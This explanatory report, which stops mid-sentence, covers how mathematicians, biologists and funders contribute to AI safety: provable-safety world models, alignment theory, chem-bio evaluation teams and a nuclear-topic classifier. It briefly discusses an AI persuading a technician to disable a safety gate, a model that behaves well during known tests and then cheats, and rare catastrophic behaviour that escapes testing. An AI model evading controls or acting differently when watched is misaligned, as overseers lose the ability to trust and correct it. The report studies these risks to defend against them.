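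Supporters reply that the measurements can be useful before the theory is complete, and some are working on the second gap. Will Troiani turns simple computer programs into geometric objects and studies the effect of small changes to their code. His work relies on the hypothesis that the geometry reflects the structure of the computation. For now, researchers can treat a change in the coefficient during training as a sign that something in a model may have been reorganised and deserves a closer look, but they can't tell from it whether the model has become more honest or more dangerous.

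### Proofs about a modelled world

*Guaranteed safe AI* is a more ambitious idea whose proponents want to prove that an AI system will not cause certain harms. They would need a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *specification*, which states what must never happen. A *verifier* would then produce or check a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

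Suppose an AI system controls the pump that fills a 100-litre tank. In the world model, the level after each minute is the old level, plus what the pump adds, minus what people draw off. The specification is that the level must never exceed 100 litres. A gate program blocks any request that would take the level above 100 litres if nobody drew any water.

The proof is short. The tank starts at or below 100 litres. If the level is at or below 100 litres when a minute begins, the gate keeps it there until the minute ends, because drawing off water can only lower it. The same is true of every later minute, so the level never exceeds 100 litres. This holds however clever or malicious the AI system is, because the proof doesn't depend on how the system chooses its requests. Similarly, when Lean checks a proof written by an untrusted model, the result doesn't depend on the model's ability or intentions.

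Now suppose the tank has an open top. It contains 98 litres, the gate lets in two more, and a storm adds another five. The tank overflows even though the proof is correct, because the proof assumed there would be no rain.

If the engineers add rain to the model, they will find that no rule for the pump can satisfy the specification, because rain alone can overfill a nearly full tank. They need to fit an overflow pipe. The failed proof exposes a danger they had missed, but only once someone has thought of rain. The specification can also be incomplete. If it only requires that the tank never overflow, the AI system could satisfy it by keeping the tank empty and leaving a town without water.

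Unlike rain, a capable AI system might look for gaps in the model. For example, it might persuade a technician to switch off the gate, which the model doesn't account for because it doesn't include technicians. ARIA, the British research agency, makes its case for this approach in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, which argues that testing will be too unreliable because AI could anticipate and exploit situations beyond human experience. But a system able to do that could also exploit whatever the modellers left out.

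Proponents fairly reply that testing has the same problem. Testers also cover only the situations they think of, and they rarely write down their assumptions. When a model is written down, a hydrologist who knows nothing about AI can notice that it leaves out rain. An operator can also compare the real water level with the predicted one and shut off the pump when they differ. Where a worst-case guarantee is impossible, a proof can still put a limit on the probability of harm. ARIA believes that people will eventually be able to build robust models that humans can inspect and that cover the physical and social conditions people need to flourish.

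Guaranteed safe AI is much more plausible for a power grid or an infusion pump than for a general assistant, at least with anything like today's understanding of people. Engineers know the rules of a computer chip because they designed it, and ARIA supports projects on verifying hardware and software. But a chatbot acts on the world through what it writes, and nobody has a model that predicts how a suicidal user will respond to a sentence. ARIA describes the technology for certifying powerful AI as "as-yet-unproven".

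### Bringing mathematicians into the field

The Sydney event ran from 3 November to 12 December 2025. Its organisers, Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson, thought many mathematicians wanted to contribute to AI safety but didn't know where to begin. They hoped to draw up guiding questions with people developing AI. Speakers included Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's research on the inner workings of neural networks, and Shafi Goldwasser, who discussed using the mathematics of interactive proofs to check the outputs of language models. There was also a session called "Making sense of alignment agendas".

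Jacob Tsimerman, a professor at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal in July 2026 for his part in proving the André–Oort conjecture in geometry and number theory. He then announced that he would join OpenAI to work on safety. BetaKit reports that he thought a machine-learning laboratory was the best place for this work, and that another researcher compared the appointment to hiring Lionel Messi as a project manager. Tsimerman had already co-written a paper in 2025 on ways AI could lead to the deaths of nearly everyone.

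In September Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), a non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area. He founded it with Andrew Critch of UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and is its scientific director. Accounts differ on whether he took a job at OpenAI. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, writes that he took leave from the university to work at OpenAI. According to Jackson, in *„Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit“*, a German newspaper interview, he founded MAISI instead of taking the job, and the institute will collaborate with OpenAI and other laboratories.

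MAISI aims to develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for measuring AI risks and finding ways to reduce them. Hemmadi reports that it will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the Bay Area for a semester to work with the people who build leading models. Jackson describes the group as dozens of theorists, including some from computer science and physics. The funder Coefficient Giving will provide an initial $10 million.

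The first full research semester is due to begin in January 2027, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. It will resemble a mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures. Tsimerman wants newcomers to learn the existing theories quickly instead of reinventing them. One of his central questions is how to work out from the "pile of numbers" inside a neural network what it has learned and how it makes decisions.

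A semester is a short time to learn a new field, as Collins's years among the physicists suggest. But mathematicians don't need to learn manual skills, and the AI researchers nearby can tell them when an assumption is unrealistic. If they go home after one semester, keeping up with models that change every few months may be harder than learning the field was.

MAISI will sometimes skip peer review and publish lecture notes or blog posts, because Tsimerman sees the work as a race against AI's growing abilities. This is reasonable, since peer review of a difficult proof can take longer than a generation of AI models lasts, but someone else must then check the proofs. Experienced theorists wrote the prover-estimator theorem, yet an error in it reached a public preprint.

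### Whether theory can catch up

Tsimerman thinks mathematicians are suited to AI safety because they are comfortable working on questions nobody has answered. In *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Tsimerman (2026) calls mathematics critical to rigorously understanding a technology's foundations. He told Be Giant that he would be delighted if someone solved the problem of safe superintelligence before his institute opened.

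The Alignment Research Center in Berkeley is pursuing a similar hope with only eight employees. Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describes its work, led by Paul Christiano, as a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods of alignment fail. The centre wants to calculate the probability of a rare disaster by examining a model's parameters, because testing may never reveal one. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in a million conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 tests is

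1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%.

Testers would need about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs about once in a million conversations, and the model would have to behave in tests as it does in ordinary use.

If a coin lands the same way up 1,000 times in a row, there is almost certainly a reason, and the centre's researchers expect the same of surprising behaviour in a neural network. Mike Winer, a physicist who joined in 2024, spent months testing his ideas on networks far smaller than real AI models. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian account of a New York Times profile, reports that he sees a 22% chance that most people will die because humans lose control of AI. He puts the chance that his centre will help prevent a catastrophe at 1%, but considers even that worth more than anything else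 mathematicians could do.

Others doubt that the problems are ready for mathematicians. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an online discussion about recruiting them to AI safety, one participant called many of the problems either ill-defined or too hard. Programs are so varied and complicated that general results about them are difficult to prove, and theorists make progress only where they find enough structure. A working mathematician agreed. Another participant thought that three times as much alignment research as the past two decades had produced would still not come close to a solution. Someone also complained that mathematics had so far mostly helped make AI more powerful, and some worried that mathematicians who joined AI companies would speed this up.

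The debate theorems turned a vague hope about honesty into questions with definite answers, which is a good reply to the charge that the problems are ill-defined. They don't show that researchers can do the same for the most important problems. One contributor to the discussion had written a survey for mathematicians, and Claude and GPT had produced over 100 pages of open problems to go with it. A long list makes it easier to start, but solving the problems will help only if they are well chosen.

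AI may also speed up the theory. On 20 November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic claimed that, working with Claude, he had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, a commentary by a mathematics professor, puts the proof at roughly 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. The commentary also says OpenAI has already retracted some of the 722 papers it published in October because they contained mistakes.

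If AI can prove theorems this quickly, finding proofs may no longer be the bottleneck in safety theory. People will still have to decide what to prove and whether the assumptions fit a real system, and a quarter of a million pages would not help with either. The professor argues that mathematics is about understanding why a result is true as well as proving it. This matters in practice for safety because engineers who don't understand why a guarantee holds may not notice when a new model breaks one of its assumptions.

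The Alignment Research Center could eventually test its approach directly. Its researchers could calculate from a model's parameters how often it should fail in some harmless but unusual way, publish the figure, and then run the model enough times to check it.

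## Organising a mixed team and protecting dangerous knowledge

To run that test, the centre's researchers would need a real model's parameters, and the companies with the most capable models don't publish them. A virologist who wants to know what a model could teach a beginner has a similar problem, because she needs a version without the filters that block dangerous questions. Scientists' employers largely determine what they can see, whether they can publish what they find, and whether they can delay a model's release.

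### Who employs the scientists

| | Who sets the question | Access to the model | Who decides what to publish | Power to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | The institute, with ministers' needs in mind | Often before release, if the company agrees | The institute, within limits of secrecy | None in Britain |
| AI company | The company | Earliest and fullest | The company | Yes, but perhaps not for its scientists |
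| Specialist non-profit | The non-profit, sometimes with a funder | Released models, and others by agreement | Usually the non-profit | None |
| Contractor | The client | While the job lasts | Usually the client | None |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) employs its own scientists in a chemistry and biology team of around 20 people, according to *Workstream Lead Chem Bio*, an advertisement for someone to help lead the team. A 2026 advertisement, *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, lists virologists, bacteriologists, machine-learning researchers, software engineers, behavioural scientists and policy specialists among the staff. One person oversees the technical plan, and a separate strategy and delivery group helps the results reach people who can act on them, according to AISI's *Research Scientist* advertisement.

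A government scientist has no product to sell and can work with the security services. But AISI has no regulatory power, and its researchers don't learn how companies train their best models, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026). Its influence comes from finding faults that companies want to fix. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it shares them with the developers. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but chose to keep it from the public, AISI got access and released its findings six days later.

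CAISI, the American counterpart, is smaller, and the United States leaves some specialist testing to agencies that already employ scientists with security clearance. This makes sense because a new institute would struggle to recruit its own nuclear-weapons scientists. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let CAISI's predecessor test their models before release. Two months later, a presidential memorandum called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

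Scientists inside an AI company get earlier and fuller access to its models than outsiders do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report the company published with Claude Mythos 5.1, says its chemical and biological testers used versions from several stages of training, including one without safeguards. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, another job advertisement, is for an expert in biological and chemical risks who would shape test plans and guide internal and outside testers.

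The employer also decides how to interpret the findings. Anthropic asked experts to rate how much Mythos 5.1 would help with an attack, from 0 (no more than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insights of a world-leading expert). Two of the three chemists judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist (a 3), and the third gave it 0. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the disagreement, but with only three ratings, readers can't tell whether the third chemist was unusually strict or had asked the model for something harder.

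Scientists at an AI company may not be able to delay a release themselves, so a biologist who thinks a model is too dangerous to release needs to know whom to persuade. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that the published safety policies of twelve companies did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit. Companies may do more than their policies promise.

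A specialist non-profit such as SecureBio can run the same test on several companies' models, and it chooses which skills to measure. One set of its tests, which Cai calls ABLE, examines whether language models make specialised biology programs, such as the protein-shape predictor AlphaFold, easier to use. Companies also run SecureBio's tests themselves. Anthropic used several on Mythos 5.1 but plans to drop one because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the model's designs would work in a laboratory.

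Non-profits depend on AI companies' goodwill to study unreleased models or models without their usual filters, such as the models in Active Site's trial. A non-profit that publishes a result embarrassing to a company may find it harder to get access next time.

A company can bring in outside specialists for a single test. Since 2018, Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had been giving people a problem in modelling and designing RNA sequences. Results from the 57 people who had attempted it gave Anthropic a human baseline for Mythos 5.1 that it would have needed years to collect itself. But the client usually writes the brief and owns the results, and specialists who hope for another contract could be reluctant to criticise the client. They may also have left by the time anyone asks what a strange score means.

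A company that contracts out most of its tests still needs a few permanent scientists to write the brief and recognise a bad result. Because those scientists work for the company, someone outside it should see the evidence and publish a verdict.

### From a request to a report

Suppose a minister asks AISI whether a new model is "dangerous for biology". The study described below is invented, but the jobs in it come from AISI's advertisements.

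The request goes first to a programme manager. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* describes her job as turning "we should probably look into X" into a research plan with clear deliverables. She and a virologist narrow the question to whether the model can work out why cells in a dish have died. They can test this, but it is no longer what the minister asked. If the report doesn't explain the difference, he may take a poor score to mean that the model poses no risk anywhere in biology.

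The virologist writes 40 cases based on failures she has seen, along with a rubric for the answers. A colleague from another laboratory tries the cases and asks for anything the virologist forgot to mention, such as how long ago the cells came out of the freezer.

An engineer then writes the software that puts the cases to the model and records its answers. If the engineer sets the maximum answer length too low, the answer stops halfway and gets no marks. The virologist, who sees only the score, will conclude that the model doesn't know much about cells.

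Changes to software can alter real results. Anthropic recently updated its version of SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test, and two of its models changed places:

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, but a reader would still have reached a different conclusion from each version about which model was better at virology. The virologist and the engineer should therefore read a sample of answers together before anyone calculates a score.

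The engineer runs each of the 40 cases 25 times, and the model gets 600 of the 1,000 answers right. The statistician now has to decide how certain the 60% is. If every answer were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.015,

which gives a 95% margin of about 3 percentage points. But a model that understands a case will probably get it right most of the time, and one that doesn't will keep getting it wrong. At the extreme, all 25 answers to a case are the same and the study has only 40 independent results. The margin is then about 15 points. On another 40 cases of the same kind, the model could plausibly score anything from 45% to 75%. Running the same cases more often would hardly help, so the statistician should ask the virologist for more cases.

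The minister may also want to know how much the model helps people. That requires a behavioural scientist to run a trial. An older advertisement for such a post, from when AISI was still the AI Safety Institute, included detecting participants who cheat or make little effort. Suppose 20% of people can diagnose the dead cells without AI and 40% can with it. If a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses a chatbot that is just as good, that group's success rate rises to

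0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 40% = 25%,

and the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 15. Honest mistakes by the virologist or the engineer could change the result in either direction, but this kind of cheating makes the model look less useful than it is.

Finally, policy staff write a briefing. At AISI, colleagues of the programme manager communicate the results. They may be much better at writing for ministers, but they did not run the study. In a one-page summary, they might shorten "We found no significant difference, and the study was too small to detect a modest one" to "no difference". The virologist and the statistician should approve the summary as well as the full report, because the minister may read only the summary.

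The work passes from one person to another at least five times between the minister's question and his answer. If each of five handovers has a 10% chance of introducing a serious mistake, about 41% of reports (1 − 0.9⁵) will contain at least one. The company may also have changed the model in the meantime. Most of Anthropic's human testers used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that the company considered representative. Every report should include the version tested and any changes made since.

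### Hiring people from another field

Engineers can't easily tell whether a confident virologist is also a good one, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) has a specialist help assess applicants for its virologist post. Applicants answer written questions, have a screening interview, and then do a take-home exercise, which they discuss with one of the institute's own experts. Behavioural interviews and interviews with senior leaders follow. Applicants don't have to be machine-learning researchers, but they must know enough about AI to question an experiment. In Collins and Evans's terms, AISI wants contributory expertise in biology and interactional expertise in AI.

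The advertisement is for someone who can separate answers that are "scientifically meaningful" from those that are "merely plausible-sounding". An employer could test this by showing a candidate two answers about a failed experiment, one clumsily written but correct and the other fluent but with a figure wrong by a factor of ten. Anthropic's testers found errors of that size in Mythos 5.1's advice. A good candidate would spot the wrong figure and say what else she needed to know before trusting the other answer. A team with no virologist yet should borrow one to write and mark the exercise.

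A university virologist might well get a rise by joining the AI Security Institute (AISI), but an AI engineer usually takes a pay cut. Most of AISI's offers for the post fall between £65,000 and £145,000. The top salary combines a £74,605 base with a £70,395 allowance, and the employer's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base. The New York Times reports that many staff turned down packages worth millions at AI companies, so the institute's engineers may be harder to replace than its biologists. A senior job at the institute, *Engineering Lead, Chem-Bio*, pays £125,000, and the advert lists only a 45-minute conversation after the CV stage.

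Confidential government work can also hold back a university career, because universities hire and promote scientists largely for their papers and grants, and a confidential report to a minister is neither. A young researcher who leaves for two years may return with a gap in her publications and out of practice in the laboratory. AISI offers opportunities to publish and collaborate, but it expects at least nine days' work a fortnight, so she could hardly run a laboratory on the side. An established professor risks less. *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, had joined as a research director. Geoffrey Irving, who had called for social scientists to join the field, became a research director at the same time.

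A secondment lets a scientist work elsewhere while keeping her old job, which removes much of the risk of moving. Universities could also count a confidential evaluation towards promotion if an expert cleared to read it vouches for its quality.

Fellowships let scientists try the field before committing to it. In 2022, the non-profit PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) began bringing researchers from the natural and social sciences into AI safety for a summer with a mentor. MAISI plans a similar semester for mathematicians. A few months is enough to learn how training data can contaminate a test and why a model's refusal to answer doesn't prove that it can't. Learning to build the software takes longer, but most scientists on a mixed team don't need to.

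Scientists who retrain for AI safety should not have to give up their original field. Anthropic's STEM Fellows, who work inside the company, recently joined its red teaming for the first time. They found they needed their own scientific knowledge to ask questions that got useful answers. Reviewers rated the plans they produced with Mythos 5.1 only marginally feasible, and the plans still had significant gaps.

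### Whether mixed teams do better

Researchers have studied scientific teams in other fields for decades. In *Collaborative Research Across Disciplinary and Organizational Boundaries* (2005), Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler examined 62 projects supported by the US National Science Foundation. Projects that combined many disciplines reported as many good outcomes as those with few. Projects spread across more universities coordinated their work less well and reported fewer good outcomes, although meeting in person helped somewhat.

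This suggests that distance does more harm than differences in training, which is a reason to put virologists and engineers in the same office. AISI asks its staff to come in at least three days a week. The evidence is limited, though, because the projects' leaders reported their own outcomes, video calls have improved since, and projects were not randomly assigned to universities. Ambitious projects, for example, may need more universities and also fail more often.

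AI safety research doesn't seem to have a comparable study of its own teams. The closest example in Anthropic's system card is an exercise in which the consultancy Frontier Design Group paired each of five PhD biologists with an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

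The specialist teams scored slightly higher than the generalist teams, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely closed the gap.

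With only five teams, the exercise could hardly have shown a reliable difference between the specialist teams and the others. Even if the two specialist teams had finished in the top two places, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick two teams from five. The exercise also can't show whether the pairing worked better than a biologist with the model alone, because every biologist had both a model and a language-model expert to help.

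A more useful finding is that specialists noticed a drawback of combining certain resistance genes that the model had not flagged. In Anthropic's other tests, people who knew how to challenge the model also caught more of its errors, while the others carried those errors forward. In a better experiment, several mixed and several single-discipline teams would write questions about the same harmless skill, and outsiders would count the faulty questions. This would cost far less than a laboratory trial.

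### What to keep secret

The better a team understands a threat, the more dangerous its notes become. An *information hazard* is a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as a threat model that marks the bottlenecks in making a weapon.

Some material is kept secret for reasons other than danger. Even harmless test questions have to stay out of training data. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute reported that several models answered more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctoral training. According to techUK (2024), a British trade association, the institute also keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests, and limits what it publishes about national security or companies' products. Someone should record which reason applies to each document, because a question kept private only to protect a test can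 be published once the test is obsolete, while a dangerous fact may need protection for decades.

Governments also restrict who can do the work. AISI's virologist must pass Developed Vetting, a British security clearance that typically requires about ten years' residence in the UK. The engineering lead must be a British national and will work on computer systems at different levels of secrecy. These rules protect information, but they exclude most of the world's virologists. A team can split up its work so that these virologists can still do some of it. For example, a foreign specialist could write questions about ordinary cell culture without knowing which dangerous step the questions represent.

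However, people who don't know what a test is for can't object that it measures the wrong thing. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch, because outside physicists found dozens of faulty questions in public benchmarks but nobody outside AISI can check its 600 questions. The institute could pay a few cleared specialists to audit a random sample, and publish the share of questions they disputed. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the question file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the questions, but an auditor could use it later to confirm that the file they were given was the one the institute had used.

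Companies face the same choice with their reports. Anthropic published a redacted version of its August 2026 assessment of the overall risk from its models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some results in Anthropic's system cards also depend on internal methods and large computing budgets that outsiders lack, though it found similar practices across the industry.

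*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined how Anthropic decided that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The reviewers agreed with the conclusion, but noted that it was based mostly on the judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts. They also noted that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of these risks, although it gave outside groups a version of the model to test for other risks, such as the model acting on its own.

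They recommended letting an independent assessor see all the unpublished evidence, ask questions and publish a conclusion. As an example, they cited a report by SecureBio on one of Anthropic's earlier assessments. The public would still have to trust the assessor, but would no longer have to rely on the company alone. This is the best compromise available when the evidence is dangerous to publish. It works only if the company can't veto the conclusion and can remove dangerous details without also removing criticism.

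### A filter for nuclear questions

Secrecy is strictest for nuclear weapons. A company can't test its model for nuclear secrets by hiring a few physicists, because the people who know the secrets can't disclose them. The company therefore can't recognise a dangerous answer.

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment. They then drew up a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon rather than nuclear power, medicine or policy. They wrote the list so that they could legally share it with people without access to classified information.

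Anthropic turned the list into a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations into categories. To test it, the company needed realistic conversations, but it didn't want to give its users' messages to a government agency. NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate more conversations, both harmless and concerning (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, Anthropic adjusted it, and they repeated the process.

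The arrangement let NNSA's specialists say that a label was wrong without explaining the physics, and let Anthropic improve the program without revealing anyone's conversations. Anthropic thought building trust between the two sides was harder than the engineering.

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it was right 96.2% of the time. These three figures reveal something about the test itself. If *h* is the share of prompts that were concerning, then

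0.948*h* + 1 × (1 − *h*) = 0.962,

which makes *h* about 0.73. Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were concerning, whereas Anthropic says nuclear conversations of any kind are rare in practice.

It also means that only about 80 of the 300 prompts were harmless. The classifier got all 80 right, but one that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts would still have a 5% chance of matching that result. Small error rates matter when nearly all users are harmless. Suppose 100,000 people ask about nuclear topics and 100 of them want help with a weapon. The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would raise 999 false alarms, and fewer than one in ten flagged conversations would be a real concern.

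The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic began using it on a share of real conversations. News from the Middle East had people talking about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as being about current events. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running. This was a fair blind test of whether it worked outside the original set, but the red teamers' prompts were deliberately concerning, so they may have been easier to catch than prompts from someone trying to look innocent.

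Outsiders could check very little of this because they have not seen the list of signs, the test prompts or what NNSA found in its year of red teaming. Anthropic says the classifier performed well in real use but gives no error rates for that use, and nobody can count the concerning conversations it missed. The test prompts came from NNSA's own examples, so the test mainly showed that the classifier had learned NNSA's categories. It couldn't show whether those categories covered everything a determined person might ask. NNSA could write a new set of prompts that Anthropic never sees, run them in its secure environment and publish only the numbers.

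Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, has a background in nuclear safety. She called Anthropic's promise a magic trick and security theatre. According to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot. This is a strong objection to any claim that the classifier has prevented a bomb. But a model might save someone time by gathering and explaining scattered public facts, and a filter can alert a company to people seeking that help. The red-teaming results would help show how much Claude could offer, but they are secret.

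Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. The partnership also depended on politics. In February 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Two Energy Department laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley, had Claude at the time, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). That March, Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026) reported that the department was reviewing all its contracts with the company, according to an NNSA spokesperson.

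Anthropic can keep running the classifier without NNSA's help. But if NNSA's specialists stop checking the classifier's labels, nobody at Anthropic will be able to tell whether an unfamiliar question about nuclear physics belongs on the list.

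## How funders and governments pay for the work

NNSA's specialists could spend a year testing Claude because the US government already employed them. Most scientists who could contribute to AI safety research have other jobs, so a funder has to pay for their time. The funder can hire them permanently, invite them to apply for grants, recruit them to a programme it directs, set up an organisation around them, or pay them for a single test. The choice matters because a virologist may need a laboratory for two years, while an economist may need only a free summer and someone to explain how language models work.

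The table lists the main cases.

| | Payer | Sum | Date | Disciplines named | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | UK government | £60m a year, plus £120m in total | From 2026 | Biology, chemistry, behavioural science, machine learning | Permanent staff who test models |
| CAISI | US government | $10m | Fiscal 2026 | Not specified | Model testing and standards |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and foundations | £27m | July 2025 to February 2026 | Economics, cognitive science, mathematics, cryptography, complexity theory | 60 research projects |
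| AI Safety Science | Schmidt Sciences | $10m | 2025 | Not specified | Basic research |
| Safeguarded AI (machine-learning part) | ARIA | £18m | June 2025, cancelled by November | Machine learning | Nothing |
| MAISI | Coefficient Giving | $10m to start | September 2026 | Mathematics | A new institute |
| LawZero | Canada and Germany | Up to C$300m | September 2026 | AI | Researchers, computers and a Berlin office |
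| AI Biosecurity Lab | UK government | £100m | October 2026 | Biology, AI | A new laboratory |

### Permanent institutes

A permanent institute suits work that must be repeated for every new model or that requires security clearance. Its biologists and engineers also have time to learn each other's subjects, which they would be unlikely to do on a three-month contract.

Britain funds AISI through its parent department, DSIT (the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology), which budgeted £66 million for it in 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. In October 2026 the government added another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If AISI spends this evenly over the same four years, it will have £90 million a year. It also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, which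 it could not buy with its own budget.

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). AISI's £60 million is about $80 million, eight times as much. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the ratio at almost six in July 2026 and reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff. A bill that a House committee approved unanimously in June would give CAISI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the right figure is closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment to provide that amount because nobody yet knew exactly what CAISI would need.

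More money would not solve all of CAISI's problems. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer reports that CAISI kept testing, but neither companies nor other agencies are legally required to act on its findings. Scientists considering a job there would want to know this as well as the salary. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI needed resources to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", which would at least let them keep a career elsewhere.

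### Open calls for grants

An open call suits a funder that knows the problem but not who might solve it. AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition that included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon and Anthropic (DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The project funds research on making AI systems act as people intend and stay under human control.

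UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* set out the research the institute wanted in each field, and focused on areas it thought AI safety researchers underrated. The fields included economics, cognitive science, cryptography and complexity theory. An economist could therefore start from a question in her own subject instead of first learning how to train a model.

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applicants. By February 2026, new backers including OpenAI and Microsoft had raised total funding to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project.

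UK AISI's *How to apply* scheduled the first decisions for a week after the deadline. At half an hour each, 800 applications would take ten people a 40-hour week to review. Reviewers that rushed may prefer proposals written in familiar terms, which would put newcomers at a disadvantage. AISI partly made up for this by helping shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. It also offers each project a researcher who knows the field and can discuss the work as it progresses. That researcher can provide the interactional expertise that Collins and Evans thought a mixed group needs.

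Other open grants are smaller. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, put $10 million into its AI Safety Science programme. One recipient is the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who studies whether attacks developed for one model also work on others (Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*). The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped pay for the Active Site trial, runs a fund that gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients after calls for proposals that covered biosecurity and cybersecurity (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). One grant went to the California Institute of Technology for using AI to detect dangerous proteins designed to mimic others.

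The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, is far larger than any of these funders. Congressional negotiators agreed to give it $8.8 billion for fiscal 2026, down from $9.1 billion the year before, and rejected the administration's proposed 57% cut (FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*). That total covers all of science, so it doesn't show how much reaches AI safety. The NSF supports a new institute that helps mathematicians use AI to make their reasoning faster and more reliable (Carnegie Mellon University's *New NSF Institute at CMU Will Help Mathematicians Harness AI*). Better tools for checking proofs could help safety researchers, although that is not the institute's purpose.

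### A grant to two economists

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and information affect what people do. Auctions are the standard example. If the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, nobody gains by bidding less than the item is worth to them, so the seller learns how much buyers value it. Economists use the term *mechanism design* for designing such rules and *information design* for choosing who learns what.

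On 1 August 2025, UK AISI's *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025) invited proposals from researchers in those fields. Applications closed on 10 September, and in February 2026 Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues were among the 60 winners. They planned to model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and to study "memory design", because developers can make an AI system forget things, while an employer can't make an employee forget.

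An invented example shows why forgetting might help. Suppose a model gains 1 point whenever it cuts corners in ordinary use, but loses 5 if it does so in a test. If it remembers how many tasks it has done and knows that the first 100 are tests, it will behave well for 100 tasks and then start cheating. Now suppose that the developer erases its memory after every task and mixes tests into ordinary use, so that the model can't tell which is which. If *p* is the share of tasks that are tests, cheating earns it on average

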